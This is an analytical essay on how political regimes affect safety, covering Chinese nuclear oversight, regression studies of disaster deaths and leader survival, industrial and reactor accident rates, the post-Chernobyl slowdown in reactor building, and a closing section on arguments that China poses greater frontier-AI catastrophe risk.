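Location may explain more. China's operating power reactors are all on the coast, many near the cities that produce the country's exports and a large share of its tax revenue. Daya Bay, an older plant in Guangdong, is about 50 kilometres from Hong Kong and even closer to Shenzhen. Evacuating such places would hurt officials, state companies and investors as well as farmers. Under the selectorate model, a leader gains more from preventing accidents that would harm the leader's own supporters. The Chinese Communist Party accepted a very heavy death toll in coal mines, where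 the victims were mostly poor and each accident was local.

A reactor accident could also threaten the party's hold on power, and officials have reacted to far smaller threats. In July 2013 about a thousand people marched in Jiangmen, the city whose territory includes Taishan, against a planned uranium-processing plant. The local government cancelled the project within days. In 2016 protests in Lianyungang stopped work on a proposed plant for reprocessing used fuel. Neither protest concerned a power reactor, but they suggest that the public can give officials reason to fear a nuclear accident even when it can't vote them out.

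This fear can encourage secrecy as well as safety. *China safely expands nuclear power capacity* (Hou 2026) reports that Dong described nuclear safety as a matter of national security at an event for the country's annual National Security Education Day. That gives the NNSA a reason to ask for money and attention, but it also gives officials a reason to keep faults secret. Dong's statement at the same event that China's reactors perform at "world-leading levels" is weak evidence, since he was describing his own agency's results.

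China's use of foreign designs and foreign help is probably its clearest difference from the Soviet Union. It bought reactors from France, the United States and Russia that had been through foreign safety reviews, and most of its reactors are pressurised-water reactors with containments. Its inspectors exchanged visits with American and French inspectors to observe construction. Under a programme that began in 2014, the EU gave 2 million euros to strengthen the regulator and promised 3 million more. The first payment was worth more than a third of the NNSA's listed budget for 2016.

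This source of outside scrutiny is shrinking. All eight reactors the State Council approved in July 2026 are Chinese designs, six of them the Hualong One. bne IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* reports that 37 more Hualong One units have approval and that subsidiaries of CNNC will own two of the new projects. If a fuel rod leaks at one of these plants, the plant may have no foreign designer who needs a US waiver and no foreign shareholder who can request a board meeting. The IAEA will continue its visits, but a 12-day visit every few years is unlikely to uncover a fault the operator wants to hide.

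### What 700 reactor-years can prove

China has had no known severe reactor accident, and it probably has not hidden one. A melted core releases xenon even when the containment holds, and stations in Japan and elsewhere that monitor for nuclear tests would have a good chance of detecting it. But the record is short, at about 700 reactor-years. The fleet sizes for 2010, 2016, 2025 and 2026 imply about 600 since 2010, and the few reactors operating earlier add roughly 100.

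Chinese reactors have had no accidents in 700 reactor-years, so the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly risk per reactor is 3/700, or about one accident in every 230 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 64 would have an accident every three or four years. The accident record alone can't rule out a risk that high, though nobody believes Chinese reactors are that dangerous.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A Chinese fleet exactly as safe as that average would have had a 90% chance of a clean record so far. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have had a 35% chance:

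e^(−10 × 3 × 700 / 20,000) = e^(−1.05) = 35%.

American plants had their first major accident after slightly more than 400 reactor-years, so a clean record of this length is not unusual even for an industry with a weak regulator. China would need about 20,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its reactors are at least as safe as the world average. With a hundred reactors, that would take until the early 23rd century.

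Smaller failures happen often enough to count, so they could show much sooner than major accidents whether Chinese plants are well run. But they are also the easiest for a state to conceal, and people in Guangdong nearly weren't told about the fuel damage at Taishan in 2021.

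## Cross-country statistics on disaster deaths and leaders' survival

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to show which governments are good at preventing them. Natural disasters are far more common, with an average of 2.4 per country per year in the data that Quiroz Flores and Smith used to test selectorate theory. They asked whether fewer people die where leaders need a large winning coalition (W), and whether those leaders are more likely to lose office when many people die. If so, those leaders have a selfish reason to protect the public.

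### Measuring disasters and coalitions

The disaster data come from EM-DAT, a database at a Belgian university that covers more than 16,000 disasters since 1900. An event qualifies if it killed at least ten people or affected at least 100, or if the authorities declared a state of emergency or asked for foreign help. In most cases two sources must report the deaths or the number of people affected. If a government concealed a disaster, the database could therefore omit it or understate its death toll. Ahlerup (2013) warns in *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* that reporting differs systematically between political regimes.

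Nobody can count how many supporters each country's leader needs, so W is a score from 0 to 1. It combines ratings of how openly a country chooses its leader, how freely people can compete for power and what type of regime it has.

| W | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | The democracies of Western Europe |
| 0.75 | Newer democracies, such as Indonesia and the Philippines |
| 0.25 | Saudi Arabia and Kuwait |
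| 0 | Military regimes, such as Pakistan after the 1999 coup |

The score is closely correlated with ordinary measures of democracy, so it is hard to tell whether a result is due to the size of the coalition or to something else about democracies, such as a free press.

### Do fewer people die where W is large?

In a simple comparison, democracies (countries with W at 1) have fewer disaster deaths in an average year than other countries, and their death tolls vary less. But they are also richer. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied 73 nations from 1980 to 2002 and found that rich countries have as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. He also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions.

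Quiroz Flores and Smith analysed 5,157 country-years, each of which is one country in one year. Their main regression uses region-year fixed effects, which means that it compares countries only with others in the same region in the same year. It also takes account of income, population and the number of disasters, and lets the effect of W depend on all three. According to its coefficients, raising W from 0 to 1 changes the logarithm of deaths by

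−2.15 − 0.080 × disasters − 0.215 × ln(income per person) + 0.252 × ln(population).

The −2.15 looks like a huge effect, equivalent to 88% fewer deaths. But on its own it describes a country with one inhabitant, an income of one dollar and no disasters, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. For a real country all four terms count. With 2.4 disasters in the year, the formula gives roughly these changes in deaths:

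| Population | Income of $1,000 per person | Income of $11,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25% more | 25% fewer |
| 100 million | More than twice as many | 33% more |

At the sample's average values, the effect is close to zero. These are rough estimates, since the published results don't give the uncertainty for such combinations, but they don't support a general claim that large coalitions save lives. The regression better supports a narrower claim, that democracies make better use of wealth. Doubling income goes with about 12% fewer deaths where W is 1, and with no significant difference where W is 0.

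### The problem of cause and effect

Even this narrower result comes from comparing different countries. Sweden and Saudi Arabia differ in building traditions, courts, terrain and many other ways besides W, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Country fixed effects remove every permanent difference by comparing each country only with itself in other years. This tests whether deaths fall when a country's coalition grows, for example after a dictatorship ends.

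When Quiroz Flores and Smith used country fixed effects, the coefficient on coalition size (W) changed from −2.15 to +0.25, with a standard error of about 3.3. Neither it nor any of the terms combining W with income, population or disasters was significant. The study therefore has no clear evidence that coalition size caused the difference in deaths, because some lasting feature of the countries with large coalitions could be responsible. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

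They reply that political institutions rarely change within a country, so country fixed effects leave too little variation. This is a fair explanation of the imprecision. They also used a procedure designed for slow-changing variables and got results similar to the main regression's. That is less reassuring, because the procedure estimates the effects of such variables from differences between countries, which are the differences in doubt.

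A better defence is that protection builds up and decays slowly. Old buildings remain after a country becomes a democracy, as do storm shelters after it stops being one. Comparing neighbouring years could therefore miss a real effect. Testing this idea would require records from several decades before and after a change of regime.

### What disasters do to a leader's hold on office

The analysis of leaders' survival covers 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004, whose median time in office was 2.6 years. It estimates the hazard rate, which is the rate at which leaders who have lasted to a given point then lose office. If 100 leaders reach the start of their third year and 20 lose office during it, the hazard for that year is about 20%.

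In the model that Quiroz Flores and Smith use for their main illustration, each disaster multiplies an autocrat's hazard by e^0.0386. Five disasters in a year therefore multiply it by e^(5 × 0.0386), or 1.21. The same calculation for the other cases gives these figures:

| Event | Autocrat's risk (W = 0) | Democrat's risk (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Five disasters and no deaths | 21% higher | 7% lower |
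| 10,000 deaths on top of that | A further 8% higher | A further 94% higher |

Deaths seem to endanger democratic leaders but hardly affect autocrats, whose 8% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The democratic leaders' 7% could also be due to chance. Democratic leaders start with a much higher risk of losing office, so nearly doubling it is a serious threat.

The figure for 10,000 deaths needs some caution because such a toll occurs in about 1% of country-years, and in only 0.2% of those in democracies. The estimate therefore depends heavily on much smaller disasters and on the form of the model. Because the model uses the logarithm of deaths, the first 100 deaths raise a democratic leader's risk of losing office by about 39%, and the next 9,900 raise it by the same proportion again, though real voters may not react that way.

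More seriously, the finding that disaster deaths raise the risk of losing office only for democratic leaders depends on which measure of institutions the researchers use. Quiroz Flores and Smith repeated their analysis with a standard measure of democracy, the Polity IV scale, in place of W. They describe the results as similar, which is true for the number of disasters but not for deaths. On the Polity scale, 10,000 deaths raise the hazard of losing office by about 29% for the most democratic leader and 37% for the most autocratic, a difference well within the margin of error. The results may differ because only well-established democracies get the top score on W.

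Quiroz Flores and Smith argue that disasters endanger autocrats, whatever the death toll, because a disaster crowds the homeless into camps, where unhappy people can find one another more easily than autocracies usually allow. Disasters can also weaken the police and army. In the two researchers' data, each additional disaster is associated with about 2% more anti-government protest in the most autocratic countries, while the number of deaths makes no difference. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the army forced survivors out of camps, schools and monasteries within a week. This is easier to explain as an attempt to prevent protest than as disaster relief.

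### Tests with weather records and elections

Weather records don't depend on what a government admits. Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, used them to study 1,495 leaders between 1950 and 2010. They compared very wet years with very dry ones and estimated each leader's chance of leaving office within four years by regular means, such as an election or a decision of the ruling party:

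| Regime | After low rainfall | After heavy rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autocratic | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Fully democratic | 62.4% | 60.6% |

Rain hurts autocrats' chances of staying in office but has almost no effect on democrats' chances, which matches the earlier result for disasters without deaths. The researchers found no significant effect on coups and other irregular exits, though they had only 251 cases. They suggest that a ruling group replaces its leader to calm the public and keep power. Drought had no significant effect, perhaps because it develops too slowly to create a crisis.

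This study also compares different countries, without country fixed effects. But the result became stronger when the researchers measured rain against each country's own average, so the wet climates of some autocracies do not fully explain it. The researchers can't tell from their data whether autocrats fell because of the flooding itself or because of the deaths it caused, so autocrats may be more accountable for deaths than Quiroz Flores and Smith believe.

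Ahlerup studied 212 direct elections of a national leader in 58 countries, comparing each country with itself. More disasters made a party with a different ideology more likely to take over, except in highly democratic countries. He also objected to Quiroz Flores and Smith's argument. If democracies prepare well and few people die, that would explain why disasters don't harm their leaders, but not why disasters would help them.

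### Voters who reward relief

Healy and Malhotra's 2009 study of American presidential elections found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15, roughly, in later damage. A disaster gives a president the chance to be seen providing help.

As Smirnov and colleagues note, Healy and Malhotra conclude that this reward leads democracies to prepare less, whereas Quiroz Flores and Smith conclude that fear of a high death toll leads them to prepare more. Both incentives could exist, because a leader who fears a high death toll can reduce it beforehand with better buildings or afterwards with a fast rescue, which voters notice.

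Leaders probably have a weaker incentive to prepare for disasters than to provide relief. At the rate in the data, a democratic leader has less than a 1% chance of a year with 10,000 disaster deaths during a four-year term. Earlier preparation is one reason that chance is so low, but the threat still looks remote to a leader deciding whether to pay for more. According to Ahlerup, a model by Cohen and Werker similarly predicts that governments will prefer relief because they can't be sure a disaster will happen, and if it does, it will affect only part of the country.

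### When autocrats protect people

Quiroz Flores (2015) measured protection directly, by counting sea-level monitoring stations, which can help warn of dangers from the ocean. Leaders with large coalitions install more of them. Leaders in every kind of political system also install more when the capital is near the coast, where the ruling group would be in danger too.

This is the closest statistical test of the argument that leaders pay to reduce a hazard only if their supporters are exposed to it. It also avoids the problem of unreported deaths. But a government with a coastal capital may want the stations for its port or navy, and a gauge is much cheaper than a sea wall or a reactor containment. The result suggests that exposure influences small safety decisions, but it may not influence large ones as much.

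Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper found in *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* (2011) that earthquakes kill fewer people in countries that have them more often, because enforcing strict building rules brings benefits sooner there. The effect is weaker in poor countries, which have more urgent uses for their money.

Keefer and colleagues also found more earthquake deaths in corrupt countries and in autocracies whose ruling party is weakly institutionalised, meaning roughly that the party depends on its leader and has no organisation that would outlast him. Their earlier working paper, which used data from 1960 to 2005, found more deaths in young democracies than in older ones.

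The finding about ruling parties suggests that the Soviet Union and China should have protected people better than a typical dictatorship, because their Communist parties outlasted many leaders. The collapse of shoddy buildings in the 1988 Spitak earthquake is evidence against this, but one earthquake can't disprove a claim about averages. The finding also suggests that evidence about military juntas or personal dictatorships, which make up much of the low end of the W scale, may be a poor guide to how one-party states compare with democracies.

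### Democracy combined with good administration

Bhopal suggested that a government needs the capacity to enforce safety rules as well as a reason to do so. Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) tested this idea on natural disasters in 125 countries in *Gimme Shelter*. They gave each country two scores from 0 to 10, one for democracy and one for the quality of its administration. The democracy score included how equally the country shares power and public services, and the administration score was based on corruption, law and order, and the competence of officials. They then estimated how many people an average disaster affects.

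The effect of democracy depended on the quality of administration. Their coefficients imply that one extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of people affected by 0.471 − 0.106 × quality, which gives:

| Quality of administration | Change in people affected per extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| 2 (worse than Bangladesh) | 30% more |
| 6 (about the level of Poland) | 15% fewer |
| 9 | 38% fewer |

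Democracy is therefore associated with less suffering only where officials can carry out what voters want. About 22% of the sample was above Poland's level and about 8% was below Bangladesh's, so for most countries the effect of democracy was not clearly different from zero.

The apparent harm from democracy in badly run countries may reflect fuller counting of the people affected. EM-DAT counts people as affected if they urgently needed help such as food, water or shelter, and a country with a free press and active charities may record more of them. Like Quiroz Flores and Smith, Ahlbom and Povitkina found the pattern only when comparing countries, and found no significant relationship within countries over time.

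They also found that good administration did not help autocracies, but their main data on democracy leave out Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, which are among the best-run autocracies. The result is therefore weak evidence about China, whose nuclear regulator has grown in staff and skill without any move towards democracy.

Epidemics are a somewhat closer parallel to technological accidents, because a government can hide the first cases and its conduct affects how far the disease spreads. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) uses EM-DAT records from 1900 to 2019, excluding Covid-19. Its model predicts about 70% fewer deaths in the most democratic countries than in the most authoritarian ones. Unreported deaths in autocracies would make the true gap larger.

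McMann and Tisch attribute the difference to fair elections and the power of legislatures and courts over the executive. They do not credit free expression, since people can use it to organise against health measures as well as to criticise a government's failures. If they are right, accountability may matter more than Sen's argument about a free press suggests. But elections, courts and free speech tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate with this kind of data.

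### From floods to reactors

Governments don't cause earthquakes, so researchers can take the number of disasters as given and study how many people died. But a government partly determines how many accidents happen at reactors and chemical plants, because it approves the designs and employs the inspectors. If one state has ten accidents and another has one, and each accident kills ten people, a regression that adjusts for the number of accidents, as these studies adjust for disasters, would make the two states look equally safe. The adjustment would remove the difference in prevention, which a study of technological safety needs to measure.

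A government can also hide an accident more easily than a flood. If disasters threaten autocrats because they bring angry people together, and the death toll matters little, then an autocrat can protect himself much more by concealing the event than by saving lives. The Soviet leadership evacuated most of the villagers near Mayak slowly and told the country nothing for 32 years. Nobody has tested this reasoning statistically, and doing so would be difficult because successfully hidden accidents would be missing from the data.

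Democratic leaders probably face a weaker threat of punishment for deaths from nuclear accidents than for deaths from natural disasters. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, and any cancers a reactor accident causes appear years later, among many with other causes. By then, the leader who neglected safety will usually have left office. Chemical accidents can kill thousands of people at once, as at Bhopal, but even there the governing party won the next state election. However, voters are more likely to blame a government for an accident at a plant it regulates than for a storm, so democratic leaders are unlikely to get from such an accident the small advantage they seem to get from natural disasters.

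The result on exposure should apply best to industrial and nuclear accidents. It may even be stronger for them, because leaders can put a dangerous plant far from the capital but can't control where natural hazards occur.

Good administration should also matter for industrial and nuclear safety, since checking a reactor takes at least as much expertise as enforcing a building code. Voters will probably be as indifferent to preventing accidents as they are to preparing for natural disasters, because an inspection that prevents an accident is even less visible to them than a storm shelter.

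The earthquake result gives reason to expect both kinds of regime to do too little to prevent accidents. Governments prepare for what happens often, and most countries with reactors have never had a severe accident. Preparation can also make the rare failure worse. Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel (2014), in *The political economy of natural disaster damage*, point out that the two costliest natural disasters on record struck the United States and Japan, where precautions proved insufficient. People build more behind a dam because they trust it, so they lose more when it fails. Trust in a reactor's safety systems could similarly lead more people to live nearby and to take evacuation plans less seriously.

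## Cross-country statistics on industrial and nuclear accidents

Researchers have done far fewer statistical studies of technological accidents than of natural disasters. The two most relevant studies use EM-DAT, the database also used in most of the natural-disaster research. Its "technological disasters" category includes explosions and gas leaks, but also plane crashes, ferry sinkings and building fires, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about reactors.

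### Corruption, income and political voice

*Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) examines whether countries with corrupt officials have more technological disasters, using data on 98 countries from 1984 to 2008. A corrupt official might sell a licence to an unqualified pilot, or spend public money on new construction instead of maintenance because construction offers more chances for bribes. Countries in the less corrupt half of a corruption scale from 0 to 6 averaged 1.17 disasters a year, compared with 2.58 for countries in the more corrupt half.

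The effect is smaller when each country is compared only with itself over time. A one-point improvement on the scale goes with about 9% fewer disasters in yearly data and 19% fewer in five-year averages. Yamamura also tried to isolate the effect of corruption with instrumental variables, using only the differences in corruption predicted by British or French legal origins and the Catholic share of the population. These estimates range from 56% to 92% fewer disasters per point, which seems implausibly large. The method works only if legal origins and religion affect accidents solely through corruption, but legal systems also differ in how easily victims can sue.

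Yamamura tested the effect of corruption, not regime type. The main regressions can't show the effect of a regime that never changed, and the sample includes China but not the Soviet Union, Russia or Ukraine.

Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?* comes closer to testing the effect of regime type. They recorded whether each of 224 countries had at least one disaster in each year from 1960 to 2016, and also compared each country with itself over time. They conclude that socioeconomic factors matter more than political ones.

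For technological disasters, this conclusion is based mostly on population density. In the main estimate, a 10% rise in density goes with 29% higher odds of a technological disaster in a given year. Doubling income per person goes with 42% lower odds of a natural disaster but only 10% lower odds of a technological one, and the second figure is not statistically significant.

Their political measures include six World Bank governance ratings, none of which has a significant relationship with technological disasters. The rating closest to regime type is "voice and accountability", which covers elections, free speech and a free press. Oddly, when natural and technological disasters are combined, a one-point rise in this rating, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, goes with 91% higher odds of a recorded disaster.

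The lack of a significant result for technological disasters is weak evidence that regime type doesn't matter. The ratings start in 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and few countries' ratings changed much in the next twenty years. The method also drops any country that had a disaster in every year, because its outcome never varies. China averaged more than ten technological disasters a year in Yamamura's data, so the test probably excluded both of the main Soviet-type states, China and the Soviet Union.

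The two studies also reach different results on corruption, even though both use EM-DAT and the World Bank's corruption rating. With that rating, Yamamura found significantly fewer technological disasters in years when countries were rated less corrupt, whereas Tselios and Tompkins found slightly more, though that increase could be due to chance. The studies cover different years, and one counts disasters while the other records only whether any occurred, but a strong relationship should appear despite these differences.

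A Swiss database of severe accidents in energy production lists 1,870 accidents between 1969 and 2000 that each killed at least five people, with 81,258 deaths in total. Countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, had 79.1% of the accidents and 88.9% of the deaths. The database is often cited as evidence that poorer countries are more dangerous. The non-OECD countries' share of the accidents was roughly in line with their share of the world's population, which was about 80%, but they produced much less energy per person, so they had more accidents and deaths per unit of energy.

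The Banqiao dam failure and the other dam failures in the same flood account for 26,000 of the deaths, almost a third of the total. Accidents outside the OECD killed an average of 49 people each, or 31 if these dam failures are excluded, compared with 23 in OECD countries. These figures group countries by wealth and region, so they don't measure differences between regime types. India, a democracy, is in the same group as China and the Soviet Union, while Poland and Hungary, which had communist governments for most of the period, are counted as OECD members.

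### Accidents missing from the data

All these studies are vulnerable to reporting bias. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy have the same number of factories, and the autocracy has twice as many accidents but publishes only a third of them:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real accidents | 30 | 60 |
| Share published | All | One third |
| Accidents in the database | 30 | 20 |

The autocracy appears to be a third safer when it is really twice as dangerous.

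Comparing each country only with itself solves part of this problem. If the autocracy always publishes a third of its accidents, a fall from 60 to 30 appears in the data as a fall from 20 to 10, which is the right proportion. But a country that becomes more democratic probably also starts to publish more. If the autocracy held elections, freed its press, cut its accidents from 60 to 40 and published all of them, the number in the database would double from 20 to 40, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that democracy had made the country more dangerous.

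This could explain why Tselios and Tompkins found more recorded disasters where people have more political voice. They question the quality of the governance data, but the disaster data is at least as doubtful. Their examples of countries with few recorded disasters and little political voice include Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Syria, where an accident could easily go unreported.

Corruption would probably bias the data in the same direction. An official who takes bribes to ignore a safety rule might also take them to hide an accident, so Yamamura's yearly estimate could be too low.

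The Swiss database treats only the figures for 1994 to 1999 as representative of Chinese coal mining, because the earlier figures were substantially too low. The main change in the 1990s was in the records, although the full series, taken at face value, would suggest that Chinese mines had become more dangerous.

### Workplace deaths inside China

Studies within China hold the political system constant, so they can show how much other factors affect safety. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared publicly traded companies and found that the worker death rate at politically connected ones was two to three times the rate at others. The pattern held when they followed the same companies over time.

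The connections seem to have protected companies from inspectors before accidents happened, which is close to regulatory capture. Inspectors reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at others, but only in years without a fatal accident. The gap between connected and unconnected companies is about as large as the one Yamamura found between more and less corrupt countries, so differences within a one-party state can be as large as those between groups of countries.

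Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie's *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017) compares death rates in China's large state coal mines as control moved between the central government and the provinces. Death rates were higher under provincial control, and the increase was larger where officials could more easily collude with mine managers. A provincial government gains jobs and revenue from a mine, so it has more reason than Beijing to overlook safety violations. The government of Madhya Pradesh had a similar conflict of interest before the Bhopal disaster, although Indian officials faced elections.

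In 2004 the central government tried to change these incentives with "death ceilings". It gave each province a yearly limit for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding a limit hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang found in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings and were much rarer just above them. Provinces have little control over the exact number of accidental deaths, so the sharp break at the limit suggests that officials adjusted the figures.

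Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and 106 people die. Officials can meet the target by reclassifying or omitting six deaths. If 150 die, hiding the excess is much harder, and the officials would have done better to make the mines safer earlier in the year. A target can therefore lead to false figures near the limit and real improvements further from it.

Some evidence suggests that safety did improve. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also set safety targets for city officials, and the link between political connections and worker deaths was weaker where promotion depended on safety. Both results rely on reported deaths, so more thorough concealment could also explain them. The fall in officially recorded coal mining deaths is harder to explain this way. There were almost 7,000 in 2002 and 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Even if officials had reported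 every death in 2002 and only a third of those in 2018, the true number would have fallen by 86%.

An autocracy can therefore make its officials care about safety without elections, if its leaders choose to. But the leaders depend on the same officials for the figures that show whether the policy is working.

### Reactor accidents by regime

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are probably the only severe reactor accidents, since such accidents are much harder to hide than deaths in mines. Two of the three were in democracies, but so were most reactors. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) uses IAEA data to show that democracies had 294 of the 363 reactors running in 1985.

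Calculating accident rates requires the number of reactor-years under each kind of regime. Soviet power reactors accumulated about 600 reactor-years before the end of 1991, and China's have accumulated about 700. The world total is roughly 20,000. Subtracting the Soviet and Chinese figures, and about 2,000 for Russia since 1991 and other countries outside the comparison, leaves about 16,700 for the democracies. An error of 20% in any of these approximate figures would not change the conclusion.

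| Group | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies, Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 16,700 | 1.2 | 0.1 to 4.3 |
| Democracies, Fukushima as three | 4 | 16,700 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 6.1 |
| Soviet Union and China | 1 | 1,300 | 7.7 | 0.2 to 43 |
| Soviet Union alone | 1 | 600 | 17 | 0.4 to 93 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The rate for the two Soviet-type states is about six times the democratic rate if Fukushima counts as one accident, and about three times if it counts as three. But the intervals overlap widely in both cases, so the true rates could be the same, or the democratic rate could be higher.

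Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference could be due to chance, so a direct test is useful. The Soviet Union and China account for 1,300 of the 18,000 reactor-years in the comparison, or 7.2%. If every reactor had the same risk, the chance that at least one of three accidents would happen in those two countries is

1 − (1 − 0.072)³ = 20%.

With Fukushima as three accidents there are five in all, and the chance rises to 31%. Neither result is strong evidence against equal risk.

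For comparing regimes, it is better to count Fukushima as one accident than as three, because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors and the Poisson calculation assumes independent events. Counting it as three makes the democratic rate look more precisely known than it is, though it does make sense for a tally of reactor meltdowns.

The definition of an accident matters more, because several smaller accidents also melted or broke up some fuel. Those in democracies include Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The Soviet Union had similar accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's unit 1 in 1982. If these are included and Fukushima counts as one accident, three of the nine accidents were Soviet. If the risk were equal everywhere, the chance of three or more of the nine happening in the Soviet Union and China would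 be about 2%.

Soviet-type states look more dangerous in these figures, but the difference could reflect one bad reactor design more than the political system, since all three Soviet accidents happened in RBMKs and none happened in China. The political system still helps to explain why the Soviet Union kept building RBMKs after engineers had found the design's faults. The list of smaller accidents also depends on how much fuel damage counts as an accident, and the Soviet list may be incomplete.

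Statisticians could use still smaller incidents to get more data. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents, left estimates of each reactor type's risk to future research. Reporting bias is again a problem with smaller incidents, because the best list of nuclear incidents is thought to be comprehensive for democracies but incomplete for other countries, according to Makarin and colleagues.

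### The slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl

So far, the question has been whether governments do too little about safety. Makarin and colleagues provide evidence that democracies may also do too much after an accident, or at least respond in the wrong way. They followed the number of operating reactors in 34 countries and compared growth before and after Chernobyl:

| Change in yearly reactor growth per country | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
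|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Allowing for income | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The slowdown was therefore at least three times as large in democracies, even though most of them did not have the type of reactor involved in the accident.

The researchers classified countries by their political system in 1985, which exaggerates the contrast. South Korea counts as a non-democracy, although it held free elections from 1987 and built most of its reactors after that.

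Chernobyl may also be less to blame for the slowdown in nuclear power. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles. Reactors take years to build, so they open long after the decision to build them. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, and most of those that opened in the 1980s had been ordered earlier. Nuclear growth in the United States would have stopped around 1990 even without the accident.

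Interest groups as well as voters put pressure on governments. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues. They did not talk more about hospitals or clean air, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) also reports that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel. This fits Olson's argument about small lobbies.

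The cost in air pollution could be very large. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze and found that it fell by about a fifth in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened. They estimate that each new plant saves 816,058 years of life by replacing fossil fuels. To find how many plants Chernobyl prevented, they multiplied the average slowdown across all countries by the number of countries and years:

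0.301 × 34 × 38 = 389.

Together these figures imply a loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

The researchers warn against taking the total literally. Their pollution data begin only in 2001, and they could not estimate how many accidents the slowdown prevented. They also seem to have counted reactors in one step and whole plants in the other. Many plants have two or more reactors, so this alone could have roughly doubled the total. The assumption that reactor building would otherwise have continued at its old pace for 38 years is even more doubtful. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thinks the health estimates are high but accepts that Chernobyl killed many more people through air pollution than through radiation.

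Air pollution has probably taken far more years of life than radiation from Chernobyl. If each of the 16,000 cancer deaths projected for Europe shortens a life by 20 years, the radiation will have taken 320,000 years of life, about a thousandth of the estimated loss from air pollution. Even if the pollution estimate were a hundred times too high, the loss from pollution would still be ten times the loss from radiation.

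The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors less safe. Democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Makarin and colleagues used records of past incidents to estimate how risk changes with a reactor's age and generation. Based on these estimates, the predicted risk of an accident in democracies rose by about a quarter of its average level, relative to other countries. This figure is a model's prediction, not a count of accidents. The model treats all reactors of the same generation alike, so it ignores the difference between an RBMK and a Western reactor with containment.

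## What the record teaches about frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Some analysts have used Chernobyl to argue that an AI catastrophe is more likely to come from an autocracy than from a democracy. But most leading developers are American companies, and several disclosed accidents in 2026 that allow a first test of the argument.

### The argument about China

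Drexel and Kelley make this argument in detail in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They accept that accidents can happen anywhere and that the United States runs a high risk because it builds the most advanced systems, but they think China is more dangerous because of how it treats risk and bad news.

They describe a "disaster amnesia" in which censors limit reporting of accidents, the public can't press for reform, and business owners take safety risks. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, for example, officials buried the wreckage. They link this to a 2022 survey in which nearly 80% of Chinese people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. China is also trying to catch up, and they argue that a challenger usually accepts more risk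 than the country in the lead.

When something goes wrong, officials hide it to protect their careers. China concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet in the winter of 2019–20 the government still took weeks to acknowledge that Covid-19 spread between people, and by then seven million people had travelled out of Wuhan. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection.

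Drexel has since developed the argument in two CNAS reports. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers, refers to the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe originating in China. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he argues that China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations. He concludes that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more for safety than limited diplomatic agreements.

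The claim about bad news fits much of the record. Soviet officials kept the cause of the 1975 Leningrad accident from other plants, and China hid the Banqiao dam failure for decades. But most of Drexel and Kelley's examples show a state making an accident worse, not having more accidents. The survey is also weak evidence, since public optimism doesn't show how carefully engineers test a model. Kelley concedes in the interview that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous.

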